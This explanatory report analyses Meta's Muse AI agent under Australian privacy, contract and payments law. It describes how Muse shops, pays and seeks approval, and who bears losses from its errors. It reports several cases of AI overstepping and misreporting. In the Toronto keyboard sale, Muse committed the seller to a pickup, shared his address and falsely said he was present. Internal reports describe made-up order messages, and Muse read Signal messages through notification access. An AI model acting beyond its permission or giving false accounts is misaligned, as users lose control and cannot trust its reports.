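A new transparency duty starts on 10 December 2026, about three weeks after Muse's Australian launch. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The duty covers only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

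According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the organisation must then disclose in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it helps to make.

Booking a table won't meet that test. White & Case's *Australian Privacy Update* lists decisions that will, including those about jobs, housing, access to health care, and eligibility for a home loan or an insurance policy. A property manager might, for example, connect a work mailbox to Muse and ask it to shortlist applicants for a flat. If the Privacy Act covers the manager's agency, the duty would probably fall on the agency, because it arranged for the program to help choose a tenant.

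The duty may still apply if a person approves Muse's choice. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it may apply even where a person makes the final decision. Neely (2026) reads the OAIC's guidance the same way in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*.

Meta's position is less clear. A builder who works for himself could lose a A$40,000 job because Muse ranked his quote last, and that might well count as a significant effect. But either Meta or the renovator could be said to have "arranged for" Muse to make that decision, because she set the task and Meta built the system that ranked the quotes. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation paper published in May, covered the meaning of "arranged for", and the regulator followed it with guidance in September. On an ordinary reading, Meta looks less likely to have this duty for errands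 that users choose than for decisions it makes itself, such as automatically suspending someone's account.

Even if the duty applies to Muse, the builder would get only a general description in a privacy policy. He couldn't use it to demand an explanation or make the renovator reconsider his quote.

### Complaints and penalties

Someone who thinks Meta has mishandled their information must usually complain to Meta first and allow it 30 days to respond. They can then complain to the OAIC, which can investigate, try to settle the complaint, and order compensation or a change in practice. The separate tort matters because people generally can't go straight to court over a breach of the APPs.

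The Commissioner can ask the Federal Court to fine a company for a serious interference with privacy. The maximum fine is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach in place of three times the benefit. In October 2025 the court imposed the first civil penalty under the Act, fining the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs A$5.8 million over a data breach.

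Even omitting required content from a privacy policy can bring a penalty of up to A$66,000, without any complaint or harm, according to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026). The OAIC reviewed the policies of around 60 organisations in 2026, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and found that a significant proportion did not comply. On 3 December, it announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under powers Parliament granted in 2024 (OAIC, 2026).

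Meta's largest privacy case in Australia shows how slowly enforcement can move. It concerned the quiz app in the Cambridge Analytica affair, which collected information about the Facebook friends of people who installed it. The OAIC said only 53 Australians had installed the app, but it had put the information of about 311,000 at risk. Somebody else's choice had exposed the friends' information, much as it had for the man with Parkinson's disease.

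The conduct dated from 2014 and 2015. The Commissioner sued in 2020, and Meta settled on 17 December 2024 without admitting liability. It promised to set up a A$50 million payment program, and the Commissioner dropped the case. The OAIC later decided not to investigate a related group complaint further, partly because Meta was carrying out its settlement commitments. The sum was significant for an Australian privacy case, but because the case settled, the court did not rule on how far a platform must protect users' friends.

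### The reforms still in draft

A bill that could make the friend's position clearer is still a draft, and none of it was in force when Muse launched. Corrs' *Australia’s Privacy Act reforms* describes it as the second and most substantive round of changes to the Act. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released the draft on 31 August 2026, and public submissions closed on 18 September. According to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform*, the draft is subject to further government consideration.

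Under Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), a company could collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so was lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". It would have to consider seven matters, including:

- whether a reasonable person would expect it
- whether the company could achieve its purpose with less information
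- whether the person the information is about has a genuine choice
- whether the effect on that person's privacy is proportionate to the benefits

Meta could point to the benefit for the renovator, who gets help with a tedious job, but the friend gets little from it and has no choice. The test would also cover email that Muse collected before the law began, if it was used afterwards. In Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, the Australian head of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that companies would need to do more than rely on consent and long privacy notices.

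The bill would write into the Act that consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. A company could collect sensitive information without consent if this was strictly necessary for a service the person had requested. This exception might cover the renovator's letter from her specialist if she asked Muse to book an appointment, but it wouldn't cover the friend's diagnosis, because he hadn't requested a service.

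Another clause covers inferences. If Muse inferred from several emails that the friend was ill, Meta would have collected sensitive information by the time Muse recorded that conclusion. Meta would then find it harder to rely on the argument that nobody had sent it a diagnosis.

Other parts of the bill are less certain to help. It would give people a right to have large digital platforms erase their information, which could help someone who asks Muse to forget a diagnosis and later finds it in an old chat. But it would also create an exception for companies that process information on someone else's behalf. Meta might claim that exception by saying it acts for the renovator, and its success would depend largely on whether a private individual can count as being in charge of the processing.

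### The regulators and Muse

The OAIC does not appear to have published a position on Muse. Kind's comments on Meta in 2026 concerned its smart glasses. She said that gaps in the law meant some recordings from wearable devices might fall outside the Act, and that the proposed reforms could strengthen protection (Maguire, 2026, *Meta, Kmart smart glasses prompt privacy scrutiny from Australian watchdog*).

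Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was more open about its dealings with Meta. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on launch day, chief executive Paul Arnold said the regulator had already spoken to Meta about the company's legal responsibilities. He said users and "the wider public", which would include people like the friend, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can examine the product and users' feedback as Muse develops. The ICO did not say that it had approved Muse.

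## How Muse makes a purchase and where it can go wrong

Suppose the renovator asks Muse to buy a brushed nickel kitchen tap for under A$300, to arrive before the plumber comes on Thursday. Muse has to find a suitable tap, choose a shop, add the tap to the basket, get her approval and pay. A mistake at any of these steps could leave her with the wrong tap or no tap when the plumber arrives.

### From request to basket

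Her request leaves out details such as the size of the hole in her benchtop and whether the A$300 includes delivery. Muse may find the answers in her email or ask her, but it could also guess. If she only wants help comparing taps, she can give Muse read-only access, which prevents it from buying anything, according to AsiaOne's *Meta rolls out Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026).

Muse can search for products in Shopify's catalogue, which holds prices and product details as structured data, or browse ordinary websites. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, found this by inspecting the app's code on the day of the American launch. He considered the catalogue exact, and browsing slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere. If a shop lists a tap in four finishes on one web page, for example, a browsing Muse has to click the right finish and notice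 whether the price changes.

Muse then chooses a seller. The cheapest shop might deliver on Friday or refuse to take back an opened tap. The renovator mentioned the deadline but not returns, so Muse may not pay A$10 more for a shop with a better returns policy. The basket can also end up with a second tap, express delivery she doesn't need or an extended warranty that the shop adds by default.

### What the user approves

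Before it pays, Muse shows the user a prompt to allow or deny the purchase. Kaziukėnas found that users can also decline Muse's checkout and finish the order on the shop's website. That takes longer, but it makes sense for an expensive or complicated purchase because the user sees the whole checkout page.

Stripe, the payments company that runs Link, says users approve the total in the chat for every purchase. Neither Stripe nor Meta promises in its announcement that the approval request will also show the seller, the delivery date or the refund terms. Muse may well show some of these. But if the renovator sees only a total of A$279, she can tell that the tap is within her budget but not whether it is chrome or will arrive on Friday.

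Missing details matter even more for travel. A hotel room may cost the same on the wrong weekend, and the cheapest rate is often non-refundable.

Meta limits how often Muse asks for approval. According to PPC Land, Meta's design team wanted Muse to stop only for actions that are hard to undo, so that users wouldn't approve requests reflexively. *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (Kantra, 2026) gives some evidence for this concern. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, approved 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue". Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. People probably also read more carefully when they are about to spend A$279.

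### How Muse pays

Link is a digital wallet that stores a customer's payment details. More than one million businesses in the United States accept it, and Muse can pay them with a method the customer has saved. For other shops, Link creates a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase, so the shop never gets the customer's real card number. Muse doesn't see the underlying payment details in either case.

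Stripe's announcement covers only American consumers. Dynamic Business lists the virtual card, but not the saved payment method, among the Australian features. If Muse can use both in Australia, some Link purchases may not have the virtual card's spending limit.

Shopify merchants can let Muse use their checkout directly. Kaziukėnas thought this route most likely combined Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, with the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents and shops exchange order details as data. Muse then doesn't have to find the right boxes on a web page, which should reduce mistakes. Meta says Muse can't see users' payment methods, and that should include cards in Shop Pay. But Dynamic Business doesn't mention a single-use number for Shop Pay, so it may not have the same limit as Link's virtual card.

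On other websites, Muse can use its browser to enter card details in the shop's form. A virtual card is particularly useful here because the shop may be new to both the user and Stripe.

None of these routes hides what the renovator buys. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, warned that an agent with access to a credit card could take in all the card's past transactions almost instantly. Link should avoid that problem by letting Muse pay without opening the card account. But if Muse can read her email, it can still find years of receipts.

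Meta also promotes Link's purchase protections, which include free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and no-fee returns on eligible purchases. PPC Land found a Link help page with limits of £500 for damage, loss or theft, £250 for returns and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. The insurance company Cover Genius assesses claims. The limits were in British pounds even though Muse had launched only in the United States, and a notice on the page said the feature wasn't available in the reader's region. Australians should check whether they have this cover before relying on it.

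### Checking what Muse bought

Users can tap Muse's avatar to open a log of its activity and the permissions they have given it. After a purchase, they can check the log against the shop's receipt.

Muse's messages about orders aren't always reliable. Katie Paul of Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, including made-up information about purchases and messages about orders that employees hadn't placed (*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, 2026). Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that the examples were "isolated incidents". He said many of the messages that seemed to belong to other people were hallucinations, meaning the AI model had made them up, and that Meta had already addressed them.

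A false message about an order doesn't mean Muse spent any money. The opposite error could cause the renovator more trouble, because if Muse wrongly told her it had ordered the tap, she might not find out until Thursday.

### Which mistakes the safeguards catch

Approving each purchase and using a capped card protect against different problems. The table assumes that both work as Meta and Stripe describe.

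| What goes wrong | Where it happens | Does approval prevent it? | Does a capped single-use card prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse misreads the instruction | Request | Only if the user notices | No |
| Muse picks the wrong item or date | Search or basket | Only if the request shows it and the user checks | No, if the price is within the limit |
| Muse overlooks refund or cancellation terms | Choice of seller or basket | Only if the request shows the terms | No |
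| Muse takes out a subscription by mistake | Basket | Only if the request shows that it renews | It should stop later charges |
| Muse tries to buy without approval | Approval | Yes | Yes, if Link issues the card only after approval |
| The seller is a fraud | Choice of seller | Only if the user spots the fraud | No, but it limits the loss |
| Someone takes over the user's account | Any step | No, if the intruder can approve purchases | No, but it limits each purchase |

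The card does little to prevent ordinary shopping mistakes. With an A$279 limit, Muse could still buy a chrome tap for A$279 instead of a nickel one. A fake shop could also take the full A$279, although it couldn't use the card number again.

Subscriptions are more complicated. Suppose Muse signs the renovator up for a design app trial that costs A$1 and then renews at A$30 a month. A single-use card should block the A$30 charge, but blocking it doesn't cancel the subscription, and the app company may still ask her for the money. If Muse paid with a saved card instead, the renewal could go through.

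An intruder in a user's account could both request and approve purchases. The virtual card would cap the cost of each purchase, but that wouldn't stop the intruder from making many of them.

There is little basis for estimating how often Muse's purchases go wrong. Sheasha expects Meta's safety systems to make mistakes much less frequent and less damaging, but Meta's launch announcement gives no error rate for purchases. We can't calculate one from the posts Paul reviewed, because many came from a group where employees report problems, and she doesn't say how many tasks Muse completed without trouble. Koh's failed cancellation in Singapore was a single test. To get a useful error rate, testers would need to give Muse many orders and count how many arrived with the right item, date, price and terms.

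### The keyboard sale in Toronto

The best-documented case of Muse making an unwanted deal involved a sale. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard.

Robb gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse could then reply to buyers without asking him each time. He thought it would still check before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

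Instead, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave him the address and arranged a pickup. Robb was away when the buyer arrived, but Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. The buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb learned about the visit only when Muse told him afterwards. He then told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

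The sale never happened, so the buyer seems to have wasted time and a trip but lost no money. Sataua reports that he and Robb eventually made amends. Robb lost privacy because a stranger now knew where he lived.

David Singleton of Meta first replied that the company had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this didn't settle what had happened to Robb, whose case Meta was still investigating. Singleton later said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". After going through the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address. He also said Meta planned to make the permission request clearer.

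Robb and Meta therefore seem to agree on most of the facts. They still disagree about whether permission to send replies should have been enough for Muse to accept an offer and invite someone to Robb's home. Even if Singleton is right that the controls worked as Meta had built them, Robb would have good reason to object to how they worked. Singleton's finding also doesn't explain the message saying Robb was there. Robb had allowed Muse to answer buyers, but that hardly means he had allowed it to give them false information.

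In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) warned that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. When Robb chose "Allow Always", he had no particular buyer, price or time to consider. If Muse had asked him to approve this pickup, he could have seen when the buyer planned to come and realised he would be out.

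Meta's promise that Muse would ask before making a purchase didn't help Robb, because he was selling. A card with a spending limit wouldn't have helped either, since Muse didn't need to pay anyone. Whether a user has to honour a deal that Muse makes under a standing permission is a separate legal question.

Narrower permissions would reduce the risk. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. If the Marketplace settings had offered that choice, Robb might have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard for a week but decided the price and pickup himself.

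Permissions that users grant during setup can also have unexpected effects. Reuters worked with staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved them through its permission to see notifications, even though nobody had set up a Signal connector. Roberts said Muse could access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. But someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise it can then read the text of private messages.

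### Shops that turn Muse away

Muse can't complete a purchase if the shop blocks outside agents, as Amazon and several other large companies do. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping agents, said that to shops, an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Unless the agent identifies itself, a shop can't easily tell a customer's order from an attempt to test stolen card numbers or copy the shop's prices. Kaziukėnas expects most website operators to block agents that browse their sites.

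Shopify requires agents that buy for people to include a human review, and Muse's approval request appears to meet that requirement. An agent also needs approval from both Shopify and the individual merchant to get direct access through the Universal Commerce Protocol, according to Manil Uppal, who works on shopping tools for agents. Few sites had adopted the protocol by May 2026, when the software company Originality.ai found the protocol's files on only 26 of more than three million websites. Google has since extended the protocol to Australia.

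Blocking can also make Muse's recommendations worse. If Amazon has the cheapest suitable tap but Muse can't check its prices, the renovator may get the best offer from the remaining shops and assume it is the best available. Muse could prevent this misunderstanding by listing the shops it couldn't check.

### A possible commission for Meta

In his published remarks to Axios about commerce opportunities, Alexandr Wang didn't specify a commission or suggest that Meta already took one, though a commission would be an obvious option.

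Suppose two shops sell the renovator's tap on the same terms, one for A$265 and the other for A$279, and only the more expensive shop pays Meta a 5% commission. If Muse chose that shop, Meta would earn about A$14 and the renovator would pay A$14 more than necessary. She might never notice, because she would get the right tap within her budget. The approval request would help only if it showed the cheaper offer or disclosed the commission.

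Meta earned US$59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, but has promised to keep Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems. PPC Land questions whether that separation will last. Meta could make money from users' shopping without breaking the promise if it took a commission on purchases, so banning it from sharing conversations with advertisers wouldn't be enough to keep Muse's recommendations impartial.

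## Who pays: the shop, the bank or the user

In this hypothetical example, the Brisbane renovator wants to be away while a tradesman sands her floors, so she asks Muse to book a Sydney hotel for Friday 12 and Saturday 13 February 2027. Muse finds a non-refundable rate of A$640 for two nights but books the room for 19 and 20 February, when she does not need it. The hotel takes card payments through a form on its own website, and New South Wales law governs its terms.

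The booking could have come about in four ways:

- Muse's approval request showed the wrong dates, and she approved it without noticing.
- The request showed the hotel and the price but no dates, and she approved it.
- Muse booked without asking her.
- Someone took over her account and had Muse book that weekend.

She can ask the hotel for a refund or dispute the payment with the bank that issued her card. The hotel's answer depends on whether she has a contract with it, and the bank's depends on whether she authorised the payment, so she could succeed with one and fail with the other. A claim against Meta would depend on a different area of law from either of these.

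### How software can commit its user

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and who can commit the principal to a contract. Meta calls Muse an agent, but Muse isn't a legal person, so it can't agree to act for anyone or owe them duties. If a human travel agent booked a room without permission, the hotel could sue them for claiming an authority they didn't have, but it couldn't sue Muse for doing the same.

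That doesn't free the renovator from the booking, because a court can treat software as a tool she used to communicate, like a fax machine. Australian courts generally decide whether a contract exists by asking what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, whatever either side privately intended. A hotel that receives a form with her name, email address and card details would reasonably conclude that she wants the room.

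The *Electronic Transactions Act 1999* deals with part of this problem. Under section 15C, a contract is not invalid "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". The section covers contracts between a person and an automated system, or between two automated systems, such as Muse and the hotel's booking software. Another section treats most online listings as invitations to make an offer. Muse therefore makes the offer when it submits the form, and the hotel usually accepts by confirming.

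Under section 15C, the renovator cannot get out of the booking merely because one computer dealt with another, but she can still argue that she never authorised it.

These contract provisions of the federal Act apply only in states without a law in substantially the same terms. New South Wales has its own versions of the rules on automated contracts and input errors, in sections 14C and 14D (NSW Legislation, 2021), so the outcome for this hotel should be the same.

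### What the renovator authorised

Actual authority is the permission a principal gives an agent. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side to believe the agent has permission. If the renovator sent her sister to book 12 February and her sister booked 19 February, the sister would have no actual authority for the 19th. The hotel could still hold the renovator to the booking if the renovator had phoned ahead to say her sister would arrange everything, but not on the sister's assurance alone.

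Courts developed these rules for people, so they apply to Muse only by analogy.

The renovator's position is weakest if the approval request showed the wrong dates. In *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004), the High Court held that people who sign a contract are generally bound by it even if they haven't read it. Tapping "allow" tells Muse to go ahead with the booking on the screen, though it isn't a signature on the hotel's terms. She gave actual authority for 19 February, so the hotel can keep her money.

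If the approval request left out the dates, she has a better argument that Muse exceeded its actual authority, because she had told it which weekend she wanted and approving a price of A$640 didn't change that instruction. The hotel would reply that it received a complete booking and couldn't have known what Meta had shown her. The hotel probably wins, because she approved a booking with it and could have asked Muse for the dates first.

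The hardest case is the booking Muse made without asking. Under the agency rules, the renovator would argue that she gave no actual authority for it and told the hotel nothing about Muse. If the hotel thought it was dealing with her directly, it could hardly have relied on Muse's apparent authority. But if a court treats Muse as her tool, her position is more like that of someone whose computer malfunctioned. She gave Muse her details and a way to pay, and the hotel saw an ordinary booking. No Australian court appears to have chosen between these approaches for a consumer AI agent.

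It would help the hotel if she had given Muse standing permission to book any hotel under A$700 without asking her. She would then have authorised a range of bookings in advance, and her complaint would be that Muse chose badly among them.

The same reasoning applies to sales. When Muse accepted an offer for Matt Robb's keyboard in Toronto, the buyer saw only an acceptance from Robb's account. An Australian seller in Robb's position would probably have to go through with the sale or compensate the buyer, because the buyer could not have known about the seller's misunderstanding with Meta.

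If someone has taken over the renovator's account, she didn't send the booking or allow anyone else to send it. A thief who uses her name doesn't act with her authority, and the hotel can't treat her weak password as a sign that she agreed to anything. Similarly, under section 15 of the federal Act, an electronic message binds its apparent sender only if that person sent or authorised it. The federal rule covers Commonwealth laws, so the state equivalent matters more for a private booking. Both preserve the ordinary rules on apparent authority.

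She could still commit herself to the booking afterwards. If she sees the confirmation for 19 February and asks the hotel for a late checkout, she has probably adopted the booking, even if Muse had no authority to make it. She should object as soon as she notices. If Muse also sorts her email, she needs to make sure booking confirmations still reach her.

### When the law excuses a mistake

Section 15D is meant for someone who types 19 instead of 12 on a booking site that gives them no chance to correct it. That person can withdraw the mistaken part of the message if they tell the other side as soon as possible and haven't received any material benefit from the goods or services.

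The renovator's main difficulty is that a "natural person" must have made the input error, but she gave Muse the right dates and Muse entered the wrong ones. The section also helps a party when someone else was acting for them, so an employer could rely on it when an assistant mistypes a date, but it still assumes that the assistant is human.

The renovator could argue that if the hotel treats Muse as merely her tool when it makes a contract, the hotel should also treat Muse's mistake as hers, just as it would a typing error. This is a fair argument, but the wording of the section doesn't easily support it. The argument would also fail if the hotel's website showed a summary page where Muse could have corrected the dates, unless a court accepted that the renovator herself had to see the page.

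If she had typed the wrong date into her chat with Muse, a natural person would have made the error. But the section covers errors in messages to the other party's automated system, and Muse isn't the hotel's system. Even if the section did apply, withdrawing the date would not by itself give her a right to cancel the contract.

Judges can also set a contract aside for unilateral mistake, where only one side is wrong about something important. The leading Australian case is *Taylor v Johnson* (1983). Mrs Johnson agreed to sell about ten acres for A$15,000 in total, believing the price was A$15,000 an acre. The High Court set the contract aside because the buyer believed she was seriously mistaken about the price and deliberately kept her from finding out.

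The hotel did nothing like that. People book rooms for 19 February every day, and nothing about this booking suggested a mistake. The renovator's case would be stronger if Muse had written in the special requests box that she was coming for a wedding on 13 February. A receptionist who read that note and saw the dates would have reason to suspect an error. The renovator would still have to show more than silence, for example that the receptionist avoided the subject when the renovator rang to check her booking.

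Hotel software often confirms a booking without a receptionist reading it first. The closest guidance on how the law treats knowledge when software makes a contract comes from a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. After a fault on Quoine's side, the exchange's system made trades with B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

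Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had set an extreme fallback price, but not to exploit a mistake he knew other traders would make. The majority also held that the mistake wasn't about a term of the contracts. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

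*Quoine* isn't binding in Australia, but its approach would help the hotel, because whoever programmed the booking system knew nothing about the renovator's plans. Even Mance's approach probably wouldn't help her, because a stay on the wrong weekend looks normal to everyone except the guest.

The reasoning in *Quoine* fits Muse less well because the programs in that case followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and its developers will not have considered this particular booking. This difference would matter if the hotel used its own AI agent, which could read the note about the wedding and still confirm the wrong weekend. That agent's developers would not know about the note, so a court that looked only at what they knew would ignore the one warning the hotel had received.

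### What the bank must refund

Banks that subscribe to ASIC's *ePayments Code* (2022) must promise in their terms and conditions to comply with it, so customers can enforce the code as part of their contract.

The code was still voluntary when Muse launched in Australia. According to the regulator's web page, also titled *ePayments Code*, most banks, credit unions and building societies subscribe, and the code protects only customers of subscribers. The code may have some influence beyond subscribers. According to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), external dispute resolution schemes treat it as good industry practice.

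A mandatory version of the code is under development. From 12 March to 9 April 2026, Treasury (2026) consulted on a draft law that includes a power to make one. The mandatory code would set minimum protections for customers of banks and other payment providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation of payment service providers tranche 1 draft legislation* (2026). But under Treasury's exposure draft, the changes would start only a year after the bill became law, too late for a stay in February 2027. During an earlier consultation, the law firm Ashurst reported that Treasury planned to update the code's content later but had set no date.

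The existing code doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers consumers' online card payments and doesn't exclude those where software filled in the card number. It is unclear who authorised the payment. The code doesn't treat a transaction as unauthorised if the user performs it, or if anyone else does so "with the knowledge and consent of a user". "Anyone" fits a person better than a program, but the bank could say that the renovator made the payment herself, using Muse.

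If she approved the wrong dates, she authorised the payment. She probably also authorised it if the request left out the dates, because she knew A$640 was going to that hotel. The code is about the payment, so it doesn't matter whether she wanted what it bought. The code's separate process for mistaken internet payments doesn't help her either, because it covers money sent to the wrong bank account.

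She has a much stronger claim if Muse paid without asking. The bank might argue that she consented when she gave Muse a way to pay, but the code requires knowledge as well as consent. She didn't know about this payment, and Meta had told her that Muse would ask before buying anything. Her claim would be weaker if she had given Muse standing permission to book hotels. A payment by someone who took over her account is unauthorised unless she knew about it and agreed.

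### Passwords, codes and the A$150 cap

Even when a payment is unauthorised, the customer sometimes bears part of the loss. Under ASIC's code, she generally owes nothing if the payment needed only card details. If it also needed a passcode, such as a PIN or a one-time code, her liability is usually limited to A$150. That limit no longer applies if the bank proves she contributed to the loss through fraud or by breaking the passcode rules. She can also be liable for more if she unreasonably delays reporting a stolen card or a security breach.

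The passcode rules forbid customers from voluntarily giving a passcode to anyone, including relatives. The card number and security number printed on a card are not passcodes, so storing a card in Link wouldn't break the rules. Giving Muse an internet banking password might break them, even though Meta keeps passwords out of the agent's working area. There is an exception if the bank promotes or authorises the service, but it doesn't apply merely because the bank hasn't blocked Muse or uses it for its own business.

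One-time codes are harder to classify. A bank may email a code to an inbox that Muse can read, or text it to a phone whose notifications Muse can see. The renovator could say that she shared her inbox to compare builders' quotes and never meant to disclose a code. The bank would have to prove that she broke the rules and that this contributed to the loss. Under the ePayments Code, use of the right passcode is significant evidence but not proof in itself.

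A single-use virtual card adds another company to the dispute. The code recognises virtual cards, but it protects the renovator only if the provider she deals with subscribes to it. If Link charges the credit card behind the virtual one, her own bank may still be liable for that charge.

Small purchases may get less protection because the code's liability rules don't apply to facilities that can never hold more than A$500. A stand-alone card limited to A$279 for a kitchen tap might be exempt, though it is unclear whether a spending limit counts as a balance.

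A customer can report an unauthorised transaction up to six years after she learned of it, or should have. The bank then has 21 days to finish investigating or tell her it needs more time, and should normally finish within 45 days. If it refuses to refund her, she can complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes with financial firms.

### Chargebacks

A chargeback may be quicker than arguing about the hotel's contract. The renovator's bank asks the hotel's bank to return the money for a reason accepted by the card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard. Common reasons include fraud, services that were never provided and goods that don't match their description.

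Booking the wrong weekend isn't normally one of them. The hotel is holding the room it confirmed, and it can produce a record of the dates and the non-refundable rate. If the renovator approved the booking, she shouldn't report the payment as fraud, because that would be untrue and Muse's activity log would probably show her approval.

A cardholder whose account is taken over has a conventional fraud claim. A booking Muse made without asking her is harder to classify, because the payment came from software she had set up herself. The hotel could point to her correct name and email address, and perhaps to an earlier stay. Those details would connect her to the booking but would not show that she agreed to it.

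If the renovator gets her money back through a fraud chargeback, the hotel usually bears the loss and may already have turned away another guest. If her bank confirmed the payment through an extra security check, card scheme rules often leave the loss with the bank instead.

Card schemes also set deadlines for chargebacks, often around 120 days. ASIC's code has its own time limit, so a bank can't refuse to investigate an unauthorised payment just because the chargeback deadline has passed. The code doesn't require the bank to seek a chargeback. But if the bank could have recovered the money that way and didn't try, it can't make the customer bear a larger loss than if it had.

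While the bank pursues the dispute under scheme rules, it must suspend her obligation to pay the disputed amount and any related interest. If it can't resolve the matter within 60 days, it has to explain the delay and update her every two months.

A chargeback returns the payment without deciding whether the renovator owed it. If she had a valid contract, the hotel could still claim A$640 from her in a tribunal, although few hotels would bother for that sum. If she had no contract and the bank refused the chargeback, she could claim against the hotel herself. It may be easier to ask the hotel to move the booking, particularly while it still has time to resell the room. She could have Muse write the email, as Dynamic Business notes that Meta's launch material promoted the agent for chasing refunds as well as planning holidays.

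### Whether the existing rules are enough

The case for leaving contract law alone is reasonably strong. The contract law scholar Eliza Mik argued in *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020) that more sophisticated software doesn't require new rules on how contracts form, because it remains a tool of the people who use it. Her approach gives the hotel certainty and spares courts from deciding what a program intended. But people like the renovator must answer for a tool whose mistakes they can't easily predict.

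In an issues paper published in June, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA, 2026) warned that as AI agents make payments more autonomously, disputes could arise over whether a consumer intended to pay and whether the purchase met their expectations. It also expected new kinds of fraud. The RBA asked whether it should take regulatory action but did not propose a liability rule.

The RBA distinguished those future payments from current trials in which a person confirms each purchase. Disputes can also arise when someone does confirm, as the missing dates show. The RBA also noted that some agent payments already carry an extra fee for merchants. The hotel could therefore pay more to accept Muse's booking and still lose the money in a chargeback.

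Banks and card companies have started with the technology for agent payments. Mitchell (2026), in *Visa adds Australian banks to AI payments programme*, reported in April that Australian banks and financial technology firms had joined a Visa scheme to test these payments in a controlled setting. Mastercard, which announced Australia's first authenticated agent transactions, argues that identifying the agent throughout a payment helps banks and merchants resolve disputes and detect fraud. Identifying the agent would help in an account takeover if the record also showed who approved the payment. It would help less if Muse booked the wrong weekend, since nobody disputes that Muse made the booking. The user would then need a record of what she asked for and what Muse showed her.

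Parts of the payments industry accept that liability rules have a gap. IT Brief New Zealand reported in July that the Emerging Payments Association Asia had formed a working group with the bank HSBC to develop standards and liability rules. It found that rules in much of the Asia-Pacific don't clearly assign responsibility when an agent pays for something outside its instructions. In Australia, the industry body AusPayNet was preparing a paper on shopping by AI agents, according to its *Payments Monitor Newsletter*.

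Britain and the United States have the same difficulty. The British law firm Ashfords describes it as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how the consumer protections Congress enacted in 1978 apply to payments made by agents.

Existing Australian rules are fairly clear about who pays when a user approves the wrong dates or a thief takes over the account, but much less clear when Muse goes beyond its instructions. When Treasury rewrites the ePayments Code, it could fix part of the problem by stating that giving an agent access to a card is not consent to every payment the agent makes. That would protect the renovator's money, but a court would still have to decide whether she had a contract with the hotel.

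The table shows the likely results before any claim against Meta, assuming her bank subscribes to the code and she had not given Muse standing permission to book.

| How the booking happened | Claim against the hotel | Claim against the card issuer | Who probably bears the A$640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved a request showing the wrong dates | Fails, because she authorised the booking | Fails, because she authorised the payment and has no normal chargeback ground | The renovator |
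| She approved a request that left out the dates | Probably fails, though she can argue that Muse exceeded its authority | Probably fails, because she approved the payment | The renovator |
| Muse booked without asking | Unsettled | Good claim that the payment was unauthorised; a chargeback is possible | The hotel or the bank, if that claim succeeds |
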